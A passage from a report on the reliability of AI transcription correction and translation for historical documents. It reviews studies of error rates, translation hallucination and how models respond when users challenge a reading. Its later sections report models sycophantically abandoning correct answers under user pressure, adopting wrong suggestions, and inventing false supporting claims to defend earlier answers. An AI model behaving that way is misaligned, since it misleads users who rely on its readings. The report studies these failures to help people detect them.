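|---|---|---|
| Claude alone | 7.3% | 15.9% |
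| Titan alone | 8.0% | 19.7% |
| Titan, corrected by Claude | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| PyLaia alone | 10.3% | 27.0% |
| PyLaia, corrected by Claude | 4.0% | 11.2% |

Both corrected versions were far more accurate than Claude's own transcription, so the drafts must have contained information that Claude missed when it read the page without them. Humphries and colleagues suggest that recognisers and language models make different mistakes. For example, a recogniser's "furr5" keeps the double r that Claude might drop.

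The 1.8 per cent CER in the paper's abstract is the modified count for this method. The method's WER was 3.5 per cent under the modified count and 9.0 per cent under the strict count, so about three fifths of the remaining word errors were in capitals, punctuation or old spellings, even though the prompt had told Claude to match the page.

Language models could also improve each other's transcriptions. When Claude and Gemini 1.5 Pro corrected each other's transcriptions, the strict CER was 5.7 per cent in one order and 5.8 in the other. For Claude and GPT-4o, it was 6.7 per cent in one order and 9.8 in the other. The paper's tables are inconsistent about which order gave which result, so it isn't clear whether GPT-4o made Claude's better transcription worse.

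Gutteridge, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Judge a Book by Its Cover*, tested correction with and without images on the same pages. They used modern English handwriting and took a first transcription from Microsoft's Azure OCR service. Working page by page, the models reached these error rates:

| What the model received | Model | CER |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected OCR, for comparison | None | 3.6% |
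| OCR text | GPT-4o mini | 2.5% |
| OCR text | GPT-4o | 2.9% |
| OCR text and page image | GPT-4o mini | 1.0% |
| OCR text and page image | GPT-4o | 1.1% |
| Page image | GPT-4o | 1.0% |

The image more than halved the errors that text-only correction left behind. But GPT-4o did just as well when it transcribed the image without the OCR text, so here the draft added nothing. It helped in *Unlocking the Archives*, where the pages were harder. A project that has the images should therefore compare correction with a fresh transcription before paying for both. (The correction results are slightly flattering, because a program restored the OCR text whenever a model's version differed drastically from it.)

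An image of the first page can help a model correct the OCR text of later pages. Gutteridge and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the OCR text of several pages but only the first page image. On the later pages, CER fell from 3.7 per cent to 1.7 per cent with that image and to 3.2 per cent without any image. In one document, the OCR program had read "is" as "15" on the first page and "in" as "14" on the second. With the first page image, the model corrected both, apparently because it had learned that the program confused letters with digits. Its changes to the later pages were still informed guesses, because it had no images of those pages.

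A model can still rewrite text when it has the page image. In DAISY's test, the tool Equalify Reflow changed Highway 4 to Highway 2, even though it gave Claude the page image.

### A model reviewing its own transcription

In *Unlocking the Archives*, asking a model to correct its own transcription made almost no difference to its error rate. When each model received its own transcription and the page image, the strict CER went from 7.3 to 7.1 per cent for Claude, from 8.5 to 8.4 for Gemini and from 11.0 to 11.2 for GPT-4o.

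In *Benchmarking large language models for handwritten text recognition* (2025), Crosilla, Klic and Colavizza had their models review the transcriptions three times. They first asked for corrections to spelling, punctuation and missing words, then for corrections to the layout, and finally for a comparison with the image. The table gives CER before the first review and after the third.

| Handwriting | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2-VL-7B |
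|---|---|---|---|
| Modern English | 1.75% → 1.39% | 1.75% → 8.55% | 2.30% → 5.06% |
| Modern French | 1.69% → 1.74% | 1.63% → 1.61% | 6.47% → 10.23% |
| Italian, 18th century | 33.53% → 36.56% | 20.55% → 20.08% | 28.76% → 31.11% |
| Italian, 19th century | 36.34% → 36.25% | 26.43% → 26.00% | 37.07% → 40.08% |

The gains were tiny, but some of the losses were large. Claude's transcriptions of modern English had nearly five times as many character errors after it reviewed them. Some of the increase probably came from rearranged text, since the word error rate (WER) rose much less when word order was ignored. Even so, a user who asked for "any last corrections" would have got a worse transcription.

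Humphries and colleagues think self-review fails because the same model makes the errors and looks for them. If "Votes" was the most probable word on the first reading, it will usually be the most probable on the second, especially since the draft now contains it.

All these models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at finding their own mistakes. GPT-6.2 Astra's corrections to the merchant's daybook are encouraging, but there the model could check its readings against the ledger's arithmetic. A sum that doesn't add up is evidence of an error, whereas an instruction to look again is not. (An objection from a user also gives the model something new to consider, though the user may be wrong.)

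### Damage from repeated editing

A transcription may go through several rewrites, for example when one model corrects it, another modernises the spelling and a third turns it into a table. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how errors accumulate over a series of rewrites. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, genealogy and music notation, with pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first. In one pair, the model splits a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them again in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original.

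Each document went through ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. A program then compared the final document's contents with the original's and scored the match out of 100. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
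| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0 | 47.5 | 35.8 |

The 19 models averaged about 50 after 20 edits. Scores after a few edits were a poor guide to the final scores. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two edits, but 48.3 and 64.1 after 20.

Laban and colleagues also gave four OpenAI models tools for reading and writing files and running code, which should have let them change one part of a document without rewriting the rest. The models still tended to write out whole files, and their scores fell by a further 6 points on average.

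These scores do not predict the damage from a correction pass, because reorganising a ledger is much harder than copying it with a few repairs, and the models also had to ignore 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of irrelevant documents. The scores don't measure the share of words that changed, either. But the errors were typically sparse and severe, and each new edit started from a document that already contained the earlier errors. An archive can avoid much of this build-up by making the modernised text and the table separately from the same checked transcription.

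### When to run a correction pass

The evidence for a correction pass is clearest when a traditional recogniser produced the first draft, the text is in English, and the corrector has the page image. The corrector can then use the recogniser's garbled words as clues and the image to resolve cases like "Ma¢". Text-only correction is defensible for a search index of moderately damaged English print, such as the crime reports, which it greatly improved. If the transcription is nearly clean, or nobody has tested the corrector in that language, it is safer to leave the text alone.

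A trial on pages with a checked transcription will show whether correction helps a particular collection, but the average can hide harm to individual pages. Ehrmann and colleagues therefore also score each passage as better, unchanged or worse. For example, correction lowered the median CER of Kraken's Greek output by 0.34 points and improved 59 of the 90 pages, but it made 20 worse.

For any collection, the project should keep the first transcription and have a program list every difference between it and the corrected text. The comparison doesn't require a correct transcription, and it shows how heavily the model has edited. On the German competition texts, Koynov and Doan found that GPT-4o mini changed 3.9 per cent of the characters, yet CER fell by only 0.4 points, so most of the changes did no good. A program can also find long insertions, such as the sentences about Mr. Miller, and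 remove them automatically. It can't determine whether "Mac" is right, but the list will show that the word was originally "Ma¢", so an editor can check the page.

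## Errors in translation

A sentence can have many good translations, while a page has one correct transcription, apart from differences in editorial conventions. "She refused the offer" and "she turned the offer down" may both be correct translations of the same French sentence. The character error rate (CER) therefore doesn't work for translation, because it counts edits against a single correct text. A translation error is a change of meaning, which someone who knows both languages has to judge.

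Readers often have trouble noticing errors in a translation. A person who needs a translation from Greek usually can't check it against the Greek, whereas a historian who doubts an English transcription can look at the original page.

### Kinds of translation error

A *mistranslation* gives a word or construction the wrong meaning. Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, had three experts review model translations of 150 difficult passages, then constructed test sentences with the kinds of error they had found. In one test sentence, the duke of Zhao becomes the king of Zhao. In another, a word for a man's grave expression gets its modern sense, so he looks "very colorful" instead of "very serious".

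*Omission* and *addition* mean the same as in transcription. In another of their sentences, "Zi Lu" is missing from "Zi Lu then said to the family", so the reader no longer knows who spoke. That omission is easy to see, but a missing clause or adjective is harder to notice because the English sentence is usually still complete.

Additions can be very small. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) describes an English sentence about the threat from "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", which a model translated into Dutch as North Korea's program. The guess may be right, but the English sentence names no country. Some added words are legitimate, because a good translator makes explicit what foreign readers would miss. For example, "Al's was around the corner" needs a word such as "shop" in Italian.

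*Detached output* has little or nothing to do with the source. In a published collection of errors from an older German–English system, Vasileva and Sim found "The staff were very friendly and helpful" 104 times as the translation of unrelated German text.

### Hallucination in earlier systems

Researchers worried about detached output well before people used general-purpose language models to translate. The neural translation systems of the late 2010s learned only from pairs of sentences, and occasionally produced fluent text on another subject or kept repeating one phrase. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) studied two triggers. One was a small change to the source, even one as slight as a spelling error. They linked errors of this kind to the way models memorise rare training examples. The other was bad training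 data, in which particular patterns of mismatched sentence pairs taught a system to produce detached or repetitive output. Training one system on another's translations could amplify the problem.

Much of the early work provoked hallucinations artificially. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) looked for them in ordinary output instead, and published 3,415 annotated translations. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022), 323 of these were hallucinations and 1,044 had less severe errors. A follow-up, *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), found that general-purpose language models failed differently, mostly by writing in the wrong language, adding material or not translating at all.

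### A benchmark made of failures

*Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Tianjin University and the Chinese technology company Alibaba, tested 17 models on translation from English into 11 languages. Sixteen had hallucination rates between 33 and 58 per cent, and the other, a small specialised model from ByteDance, reached 84 per cent.

Those rates depend on how the researchers chose the texts. They first had four models translate about 4.07 million texts, producing some 16 million translations. Three other models flagged possible hallucinations, and professional linguists checked them. The 5,435 confirmed cases became the benchmark. A rate of 33 per cent therefore means that a model hallucinated on a third of the texts where one of the four had already done so.

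The confirmed cases are about 0.03 per cent of the original translations, or one in 3,000. This is a minimum, since the automatic filter will have missed some, but it is roughly a thousand times lower than the lowest rate on the benchmark. Wu and colleagues report that the rate in the bulk data was highest, at about 0.24 per cent, for texts of under 50 characters and lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters.

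About two thirds of the failures from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were in the wrong language, such as Spanish instead of Portuguese, which a simple program can detect. Invented details are harder to spot. One model's Chinese translation of a sentence about getting a television box added that the writer had bought it on Tmall, Alibaba's shopping site. Additions of this kind made up 69 per cent of the failures from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

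The benchmark does not count ordinary mistranslations or omissions, and it deliberately leaves out minor additions, so neither 33 per cent nor 0.03 per cent estimates how often a translation is wrong. All the source texts were in modern English, whereas historians mostly need translation from older languages that appear much less in models' training data.

### Expert evaluations of ancient texts

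*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of translation from an ancient language. It uses 20 passages of about 215 words each from two works by Galen, a second-century Greek physician. *On Mixtures* explains a theory of bodily qualities and has two recent English translations. *On the Composition of Drugs according to Kinds* is a huge collection of recipes that nobody had translated into English.

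Three models translated each passage. At least two specialists then reviewed every translation without knowing which model had produced it, and settled their differences by discussion. They graded each error by severity and calculated

score = 100 − 100 × (minor + 5 × major + 25 × critical) / words

where the first three terms are counts of errors. A score of 95 or more meant that a reader could rely on the translation for the main claims and concepts, and below 87 it failed.

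| Model | *On Mixtures*, score | Critical errors | *Composition of Drugs*, score | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.1 | 1 | 83.4 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.2 | 0 | 81.2 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | 92.3 | 4 | 74.9 | 24 |

That is roughly one critical error in every 1,300 words of *On Mixtures* and one in every 110 words of the drug recipes. The average scores show only part of this difference, because one critical error in a 215-word passage lowers the score by 11.6 points, so a translation with no other fault would score 88.4 and pass. When Zainaldin and colleagues failed every translation that had a critical error, 87 per cent of the translations of *On Mixtures* passed, but only 43 per cent of those of the drug recipes did.

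Two passages packed with ingredients account for most of the points lost on the drug recipes. Without them, the average for the recipes rises from 79.9 to 91.4, not far below the 95.2 for *On Mixtures*. GPT-5 made 13 critical errors in one of the two passages and scored zero. Of the 57 critical errors in the recipes, 20 involved minerals and 15 involved plants. Scholars still disagree about what some of the ingredient names mean, but others, such as the words for sage and papyrus, have plain English equivalents.

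Rare vocabulary was a good warning sign of a poor translation. The researchers calculated the share of each passage's words that were missing from a 10-million-word collection of mostly literary Greek or appeared there fewer than 50 times. This share was above 40 per cent in the two disastrously translated passages and below 25 per cent in all the others. Its correlation with the score was −0.97 across the ten recipe passages, but weakened to −0.71 without those two, on only eight passages. The count is still useful for finding the worst passages, and a project can do it without anyone who reads Greek.

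In a much larger study, *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) had DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and Grok 4.3 each translate 15,493 short passages from Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist scriptures. Three stronger models judged a sample of 3,000 translations, with a published English version for reference. Metzger estimates from their verdicts that 2.9 per cent of all the translations had a major error and 9.3 per cent a minor one. At that rate, a single model's translation of all 15,493 passages would have major errors in about 450 of them.

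The true figure is probably lower. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, reviewed 500 of the same translations and found errors in 190, whereas the models had flagged 287. Most of the disagreement was over minor errors, which are hard to distinguish from defensible renderings. However, the review relied on one person's judgement, and the Galen specialists had to discuss many borderline cases before they agreed.

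Results for one kind of text don't carry over to another, even in the same language. *TabletCraft* (2026), a paper on translating Akkadian, a language of ancient Mesopotamia, cites recent competitions in which systems trained on royal inscriptions did markedly worse on merchants' letters. Large bilingual dictionaries did not eliminate the difference. A historian translating recipes or invoices should expect more errors than the same system makes on philosophy or scripture.

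### Recalling a published translation

Models may do well on famous works partly because their training data included translations of them. In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could recognise 20 English novels from excerpts machine-translated into six languages, including Yoruba and Tahitian. They first checked that no translations into these languages existed. GPT-4o named the author and title 69 per cent of the time. It filled in a missing character's name only 6 per cent of the time, so recognising a book is much easier than recalling its exact words.

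The Galen study looked for signs of recall using BLEU, a standard measure of how many short runs of words a translation shares with human ones. The score was 33 for *On Mixtures* and 17 for the drug recipes. The gap was almost as wide when the researchers left out the three hardest recipe passages, although the experts' scores for the two works then differed by only 2.1 points. The models may therefore have reused phrases from the published translations of *On Mixtures*.

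At least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. *On Mixtures* had two human translations, and BLEU gives credit for matching either, while the recipes had only one, written by a member of the team. None of the scores was high enough to suggest that a model had copied a translation outright. Quinjica and colleagues also found little sign of memorisation in GPT-4o mini's translations from Classical Chinese, although the source texts and their English translations are widely available online.

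Recall would matter most for a manuscript that differs from the standard edition. If a scribe changed a line of a well-known poem, a model that recognises the poem may translate the familiar line instead, producing an accurate translation of the wrong text. A test on famous works can't rule this out, so an evaluation that includes untranslated texts is a better guide to how a model will handle an unpublished letter.

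### A misreading carried into translation

When a model transcribes a document and then translates its own transcription, the second step can hide an error in the first. Take an invented line from a Spanish will:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| On the page | Dejó la casa a su hija mayor |
| Transcription | Dejó la casa a su hijo mayor |
| Translation | He left the house to his eldest son |
| Translation back into Spanish | Dejó la casa a su hijo mayor |

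On the original page, the house goes to the eldest daughter, "hija". The transcription has "hijo", son, because the final "a" was unclear and the model's language prior favoured a male heir. One character in 28 is wrong, a character error rate (CER) of 3.6 per cent. The rest of the line is consistent with the error because "mayor" has the same form for a son and a daughter. The translation correctly renders "hijo" as "son", so the house goes to the eldest son instead of the eldest daughter.

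The English may contain a second error, this one introduced in translation. "Dejó" can mean either "he left" or "she left", and English needs a pronoun, so "He" is wrong if the will is a widow's.

Translation, like text-only correction, can hide damage that was obvious in the transcription. For example, a model would probably translate "hij¢ mayor" as "eldest son".

In *When Simpler Is Better*, Bui, Arafat and colleagues (2026) tested complete pipelines of this kind on medieval Latin manuscripts. They matched 1,383 manuscript lines with expert transcriptions and English translations, then had GPT-4o translate the lines with different kinds of help. Giving it the image and the raw output of a specialised recogniser worked best overall. Adding a correction step or dictionary extracts lowered average quality, partly because faulty corrections interfered with the translation.

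They also found that the recogniser with the fewest character errors did not lead to the best translations. Medieval scribes abbreviated heavily, and a recogniser that writes the words out in full helps the translator but scores worse when its output is compared with a transcription that keeps the abbreviations. A project producing both a scholarly text and a translation may therefore need two versions of the transcription.

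The lines come from Ovid, Catullus, Cicero and Quintilian, whose works have been available in English for centuries. GPT-4o may have recognised some of them despite a garbled transcription, which would make the pipeline look more tolerant of misreadings than it would be on an unknown charter. An easily detected failure was its refusal to translate up to 24 per cent of the lines when the transcription was very noisy, apparently because the garbled text resembled an attack on the system.

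### Back-translation

A common check is to translate the English back into the original language and compare the result with the source. In the will, the back-translation matches the Spanish transcription exactly, although the heir is wrong and the pronoun "He" may be wrong too. The check can't expose a misreading because it starts from the transcription. It also can't show whether "He" is correct, because Spanish doesn't need the pronoun and the back-translation leaves it out.

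Back-translation can also hide some mistranslations by reversing them. The Chinese word mistranslated as "very colorful" is a likely translation of that phrase, so translating it back could restore the original character and hide the error. With a famous text, the model doing the back-translation might even supply the original from memory. Metzger instructed the model not to reconstruct the source, for this reason or a similar one, but a model may not follow such an instruction.

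Metzger measured how much back-translation helps. GPT-5.5 translated the 3,000 English passages in the sample back into Pali, and a program ranked them by how much of the original wording had been lost. The worst-ranked fifth contained 67 per cent of the major errors, but more than three quarters of the passages in it had no major error. A score based on rare wording in the source and disagreement between translations found 71 per cent, and adding back-translation raised this only to 72.5 per cent. (The sample contained an unusually large number of risky passages, so all these figures would probably be lower on the full collection.)

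A bad back-translation is a reason to recheck the passage, but a good one is weak evidence that the translation is right.

### Automatic quality estimation

Quality estimation software predicts how good a translation is from the source and the translation alone. Most estimators are trained on people's ratings of modern texts, and they do poorly on the errors this report covers. In a small trial on Pali, Metzger found that the estimator COMETKiwi ranked translations almost at random. Vasileva and Sim tested their company's estimator on 197 translations from English into Italian, 22 of which had small additions. It found four of the 22, even after extra training on examples of added text.

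Scoring programs that also use a human translation for comparison may miss a complete failure too. COMET, one of the most widely used, gave 73.3 out of 100 to the Galen translation that the specialists scored at zero, close to its average of 76.3 for all the drug recipes.

Quinjica and colleagues tested several such programs on 1,031 pairs of translations that differed by one deliberate error, and on 334 pairs that differed by a harmless edit. They conclude that no program reliably detected a wrong title or tense, and that some preferred translations with a missing subject. Their results do not establish the second claim, because they rescaled each program's score changes. The rescaled changes average about zero for every program, so a negative value may only mean that the score fell by less than usual.

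Comparing errors with harmless edits avoids this problem and supports their concern about titles. For the version of MetricX-24 that needs no human translation, changing a duke to a king had about the same effect on the score as removing a space from a name.

Asking a capable language model to grade the translation works better. Metzger had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 score each passage from 0 to 100 without seeing the published version. The tenth of passages with the lowest average scores contained 82 per cent of the major errors. But the same three models had decided which errors were major, so some agreement was inevitable.

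Metzger's review is a fairer test. The lowest-scoring fifth of those 500 translations contained 67 of the 91 major errors Metzger marked, and nearly every translation in it had an error. The paper also reports that the lowest tenth contained 47 per cent of the major errors, compared with 82, but that tenth had only 50 translations and so could not have contained more than 55 per cent.

The judges were stronger than the translating models. When Metzger used judges about as strong as the translators, the share of major errors in the lowest tenth of the sample fell from 82 to 61 per cent. A user who translated a text with the best model available should expect a result closer to 61 per cent. In either case, the judge grades the translation against the transcription, so it would give "eldest son" full marks.

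### Word-by-word glosses

A gloss puts the meaning of each source word beneath it, in the original order. For the will it might read:

| Dejó | la | casa | a | su | hijo | mayor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left (he or she) | the | house | to | his or her | son | eldest |

The gloss shows that "He" was the translator's choice, and it makes additions and omissions easier to see because every English word should have a counterpart. It doesn't correct the misreading, but it lets a reader who knows no Spanish see that the inheritance depends on the word "hijo" and check that word's last letter on the page.

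Vasileva and Sim automated part of this idea. Their program links each word of a translation to a word in the source and flags any place where two or more words in a row have no link. It found 17 of the 22 small additions, while the estimator found four, but it also raised 59 false alarms. Many arose because languages divide up meaning differently. For example, the English "get" became three words in Italian. The program missed a "view of the sea" that had become a "breathtaking view", and flagging single words produced too many false alarms to be useful.

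A gloss is less useful for detecting mistranslations if the same model writes it, because a model that confuses two plants in the translation will probably confuse them in the gloss too. A specialist dictionary provides an independent check on names of substances, titles and other technical terms.

### Comparison with a published translation

If someone has already translated the text, a reader can compare the two versions without knowing the source language. Differences in wording mean little. Specialists gave one of GPT-5's translations from the drug recipes 97.8, but it scored only 17.6 on BLEU, because it was accurate but worded differently from the human translation. The differences worth checking are in who did what, in numbers and names, and in anything present in only one version.

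Even then, the published translator may have worked from a different edition or made mistakes. If the model was trained on that translation, the two versions are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Most archival documents have no published translation, but related ones sometimes do. A project can have a model translate those first and compare the results with the human translations to estimate how often it will make mistakes on the rest. The two sets have to match closely. In the Galen study, a trial on *On Mixtures* would have given little warning of the model's errors in the recipes, even though Galen wrote both.

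## What happens when a user challenges a reading

Suppose a historian suspects that the surname "Mac" in a model's transcription should be "Mae", and asks the model, "Are you sure?" There are five possible outcomes:

| First reading | Model's response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Keeps it | The transcription stays correct |
| Right | Changes it | A correct reading is lost |
| Wrong | Keeps it | The error stays, and now seems to have passed a check |
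| Wrong | Changes it to the right reading | The error is fixed |
| Wrong | Changes it to another wrong reading | A new error replaces the old one |

The historian can't tell from the reply which of these has happened. A firm "Yes, the name is Mac" reads the same whether "Mac" is right or wrong. A model that apologizes may fix an error, replace it with another or replace a correct reading with a wrong one. The last is a false correction, and the historian is likely to trust it because it followed a check.

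Researchers have measured how often models respond in each way, but they used mathematics, quiz and factual questions rather than disputed transcriptions.

### Five models and three kinds of challenge

Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five models 5,111 mathematical word problems, 2,600 of which had no answer. One of these, for example, put minus six crayons in each row. The models should have said that these problems had no answer, much as a transcriber should mark a word hidden by a stain as illegible.

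The researchers then challenged every answer in three separate ways. They asked "Are you sure?", "Are you sure that *this answer* is correct?" with the model's own answer filled in, and "Shouldn't it be 36?", which was always wrong. This produced 76,665 replies. The table gives the range across the three challenges for four of the models. The first two columns cover problems that had an answer.

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Wrong answers kept, unanswerable problems |
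|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99–100% | 72–73% | 73–77% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 97–100% | 75–82% | 77–92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 57–59% | 43–48% |
| DeepSeek R1-distill-llama-70b | 57–69% | 38% at most | 44–51% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 almost never gave up a right answer, but they also kept about three quarters or more of their wrong ones, and corrected only 5 to 10 per cent of them. DeepSeek's model corrected 62 to 70 per cent of its wrong answers to the answerable problems. But 95 per cent of its first answers were right, so it had far more to lose than to gain. At the rates in the table, a plain "Are you sure?" cost it about 1,000 right answers and fixed about 80 wrong ones. (The paper's appendix gives the model an accuracy of 37 per cent after the challenges, which is lower than these rates allow, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.)

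When the user suggested 36, the fifth model, the small Mistral 7B, replaced 79 per cent of its wrong answers to the answerable problems with new wrong answers.

Claude was more willing than GPT-4o to reconsider, but it was also easier to mislead when a problem had no answer. When the user suggested 36 as the answer, Claude adopted it for 1,127 of the 2,600 unanswerable problems. GPT-4o showed no tendency to adopt the number.

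Models also sometimes switch to a wrong answer when challenged after correctly responding that a problem has no answer. This happened in 10 to 14 per cent of cases with GPT-4o and 12 to 31 per cent with DeepSeek's model. If the same happens in transcription, asking "Are you sure?" about a word marked "[illegible]" will sometimes produce an invented word.

A model's reply to a challenge is weak evidence of whether its first answer was right. GPT-4o's first answers to the answerable problems were right 97 per cent of the time. Of the answers it kept when challenged, about 98 per cent were right, so its insistence added almost no evidence. When it changed an answer, the first one had been right nearly half the time. When DeepSeek's model changed an answer after "Are you sure?", the first one had been right about nine times in ten, so an apology from it would be weaker evidence of an error than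 one from GPT-4o.

The figures for wrong answers to the answerable problems are imprecise because GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Claude each got fewer than 100 of those problems wrong. All five models also have successors.

### The influence of the first answer

In an ordinary chat, the model receives its earlier answers along with each new message. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested how much this matters. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it that another model had answered the same question, stated that model's accuracy, and asked for a final choice. The researchers had invented the other model, so they could make its answer agree or disagree with Gemma's, or leave it out. They either showed Gemma its own first answer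 or replaced it with "xx".

Overall, Gemma changed its first answer 13.1 per cent of the time when that answer was visible to it and 32.5 per cent when it was hidden. When the advice disagreed with the first answer, the rates were 39.2 and 85.0 per cent. When the first answer was visible and the advice agreed or was missing, Gemma never changed it.

This bias disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from another model. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2 per cent of the time when it was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden, which is not a significant difference. So Gemma was not simply sticking with any answer it could see.

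Gemma was not ignoring the question either. In an easier test, it had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its visible answer with the wrong one. It rejected the planted answer 74.5 per cent of the time, but changed its own answer only 8.8 per cent of the time. A model may therefore drop an obviously wrong answer that it can easily check, but a doubtful letter in old handwriting is much harder to check.

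The bias also persisted when the evidence was in the prompt. In a test with invented cities, whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt, Gemma changed 17.2 per cent of its answers when they were visible and 33.2 per cent when they were hidden. This test is closer to a disputed transcription, where the page image is normally still in the conversation.

Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident in "Mac", and a reader who is right 70 per cent of the time says "Mae". If those are the only two candidates, Bayes' rule gives

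p(Mac) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

The model should become less confident but keep "Mac". When advice disagreed with Gemma's first answer and that answer was hidden, its confidence fell on average by 2.6 times as much as the rule prescribes. In this example, its confidence would fall from 80 to about 37 per cent, and it would switch to "Mae". Advice that agreed had only about 1.1 times the prescribed effect.

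When an adviser was only 50 per cent accurate on a two-way choice, which is no better than a coin toss, Gemma still usually switched to the adviser's answer unless its own confidence was above about 77 per cent.

The same model can therefore keep its first answer too often when that answer is shown to it, and change it too readily when someone disagrees. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answers too often. But the disagreement in their experiment was presented as coming from another model with a stated accuracy, and a human user may have a different effect.

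### When the user suggests another reading

A historian who disputes "Mac" often says what the name should be. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested challenges of this kind with eight models and multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine and logic. They picked questions on which the tested model and another model had given different answers, exactly one of which was correct. The tested model's first answer was correct about half the time.

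The researchers presented the other answer in several ways. In some tests, it came from the user as an objection. In another, the model received both answers in a single prompt and had to judge between them. The averages were:

| How the other answer was presented | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 31% | 56% |
| Neutral request to assess the other answer, no reasoning | 16% | 32% |
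| Objection with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% |

The blunt assertion corrected the most errors, but only because the models accepted it almost regardless of whether it was right. They were also more likely to accept an answer that came with full reasoning than a bare answer, even when the reasoning was wrong. A historian with a detailed but mistaken argument about letter shapes might therefore get a model to accept a wrong reading.

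By these rates, objecting with "The answer should be C" does more good than harm only if more than 45 per cent of the disputed answers were wrong to begin with. For the side-by-side comparison, the threshold is 36 per cent. In a transcription with one wrong word in 50, challenging words at random would therefore do far more harm than good. It makes more sense to challenge only the readings that already look suspicious. The thresholds would be higher for users who sometimes suggest wrong corrections, because in the experiment the suggested answer was right whenever the first one was wrong.

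Individual models also varied widely around these averages. GPT-4.1 abandoned 10 per cent of its right answers when challenged with "Are you sure? I think the answer is C", while Llama 3.3 70B abandoned 89 per cent.

A model may change its reading when challenged because it defers to the user or because it can't work out the correct one. The second is especially plausible for languages that the model reads badly. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026) separates the two by first checking whether a model answers correctly without pressure, and then whether it keeps that answer under pressure. It found that being good at a language did not always prevent a model from changing its answer, so a model that transcribes French well may still drop a correct French reading when a user objects.

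### Disagreement that the user doesn't notice

Sometimes the model disagrees so gently that the user misses it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined replies from seven models to people who made a false statement while asking for help with study or research. The models pushed back in 65 per cent of the replies. Disagreement was mixed with praise or agreement in 29 per cent of all replies, and in 60 per cent of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

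The researchers then had 300 people rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading such replies. When a reply plainly said that the statement was wrong, English speakers rated the statement as inaccurate only 47 per cent of the time, and German speakers 44 per cent. When the disagreement was indirect, both figures were about 29 per cent. Among Chinese speakers, however, the only replies that significantly changed beliefs were those that began with affirmation and then disagreed indirectly.

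The replies were long and technical, averaging 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines expressed the disagreement. The historian could still miss a disagreement in an answer about one surname, even though it would be shorter and easier to follow. If the historian suggests "Mae" and the model replies, "That's a perceptive suggestion, although the final letter may be closer to a c", the historian could easily take this as support.

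### How a model makes up a defence

If the historian asks why the model read the name as "Mac", it might reply, "The last letter is an open curve with no crossbar, which is how this writer forms a c." Although this sounds like a description of the ink, the model is likely to describe a c whatever the page shows, because "Mac" is already in the text it is continuing.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found errors of this kind in the ChatGPT and GPT-4 of that year. They asked 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and airline routes. More than 95 per cent of the time, the models began with "Yes" or "No" and only then gave an explanation. When the answer was wrong, the explanation often contained a false claim that supported it. GPT-4, for example, wrote that 9,677 was not a prime number because it equalled 13 × 745.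 (That product is 9,685.)

The researchers then asked each model about its own false claims in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67 per cent of them and GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent. The researchers conclude that the models made claims they could recognise as false in order to stay consistent with an earlier answer. The percentages may overstate the models' ability to recognise false claims, because every claim counted was false, so a model that tended to answer "No" would also have done well.

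The models gave far fewer wrong answers when asked to reason before answering. But when GPT-4 still got a question wrong, it made a false claim of this kind about 95 per cent of the time. It is therefore worth asking the model to describe the letters of a disputed word before it names the word, though the description may still be wrong.

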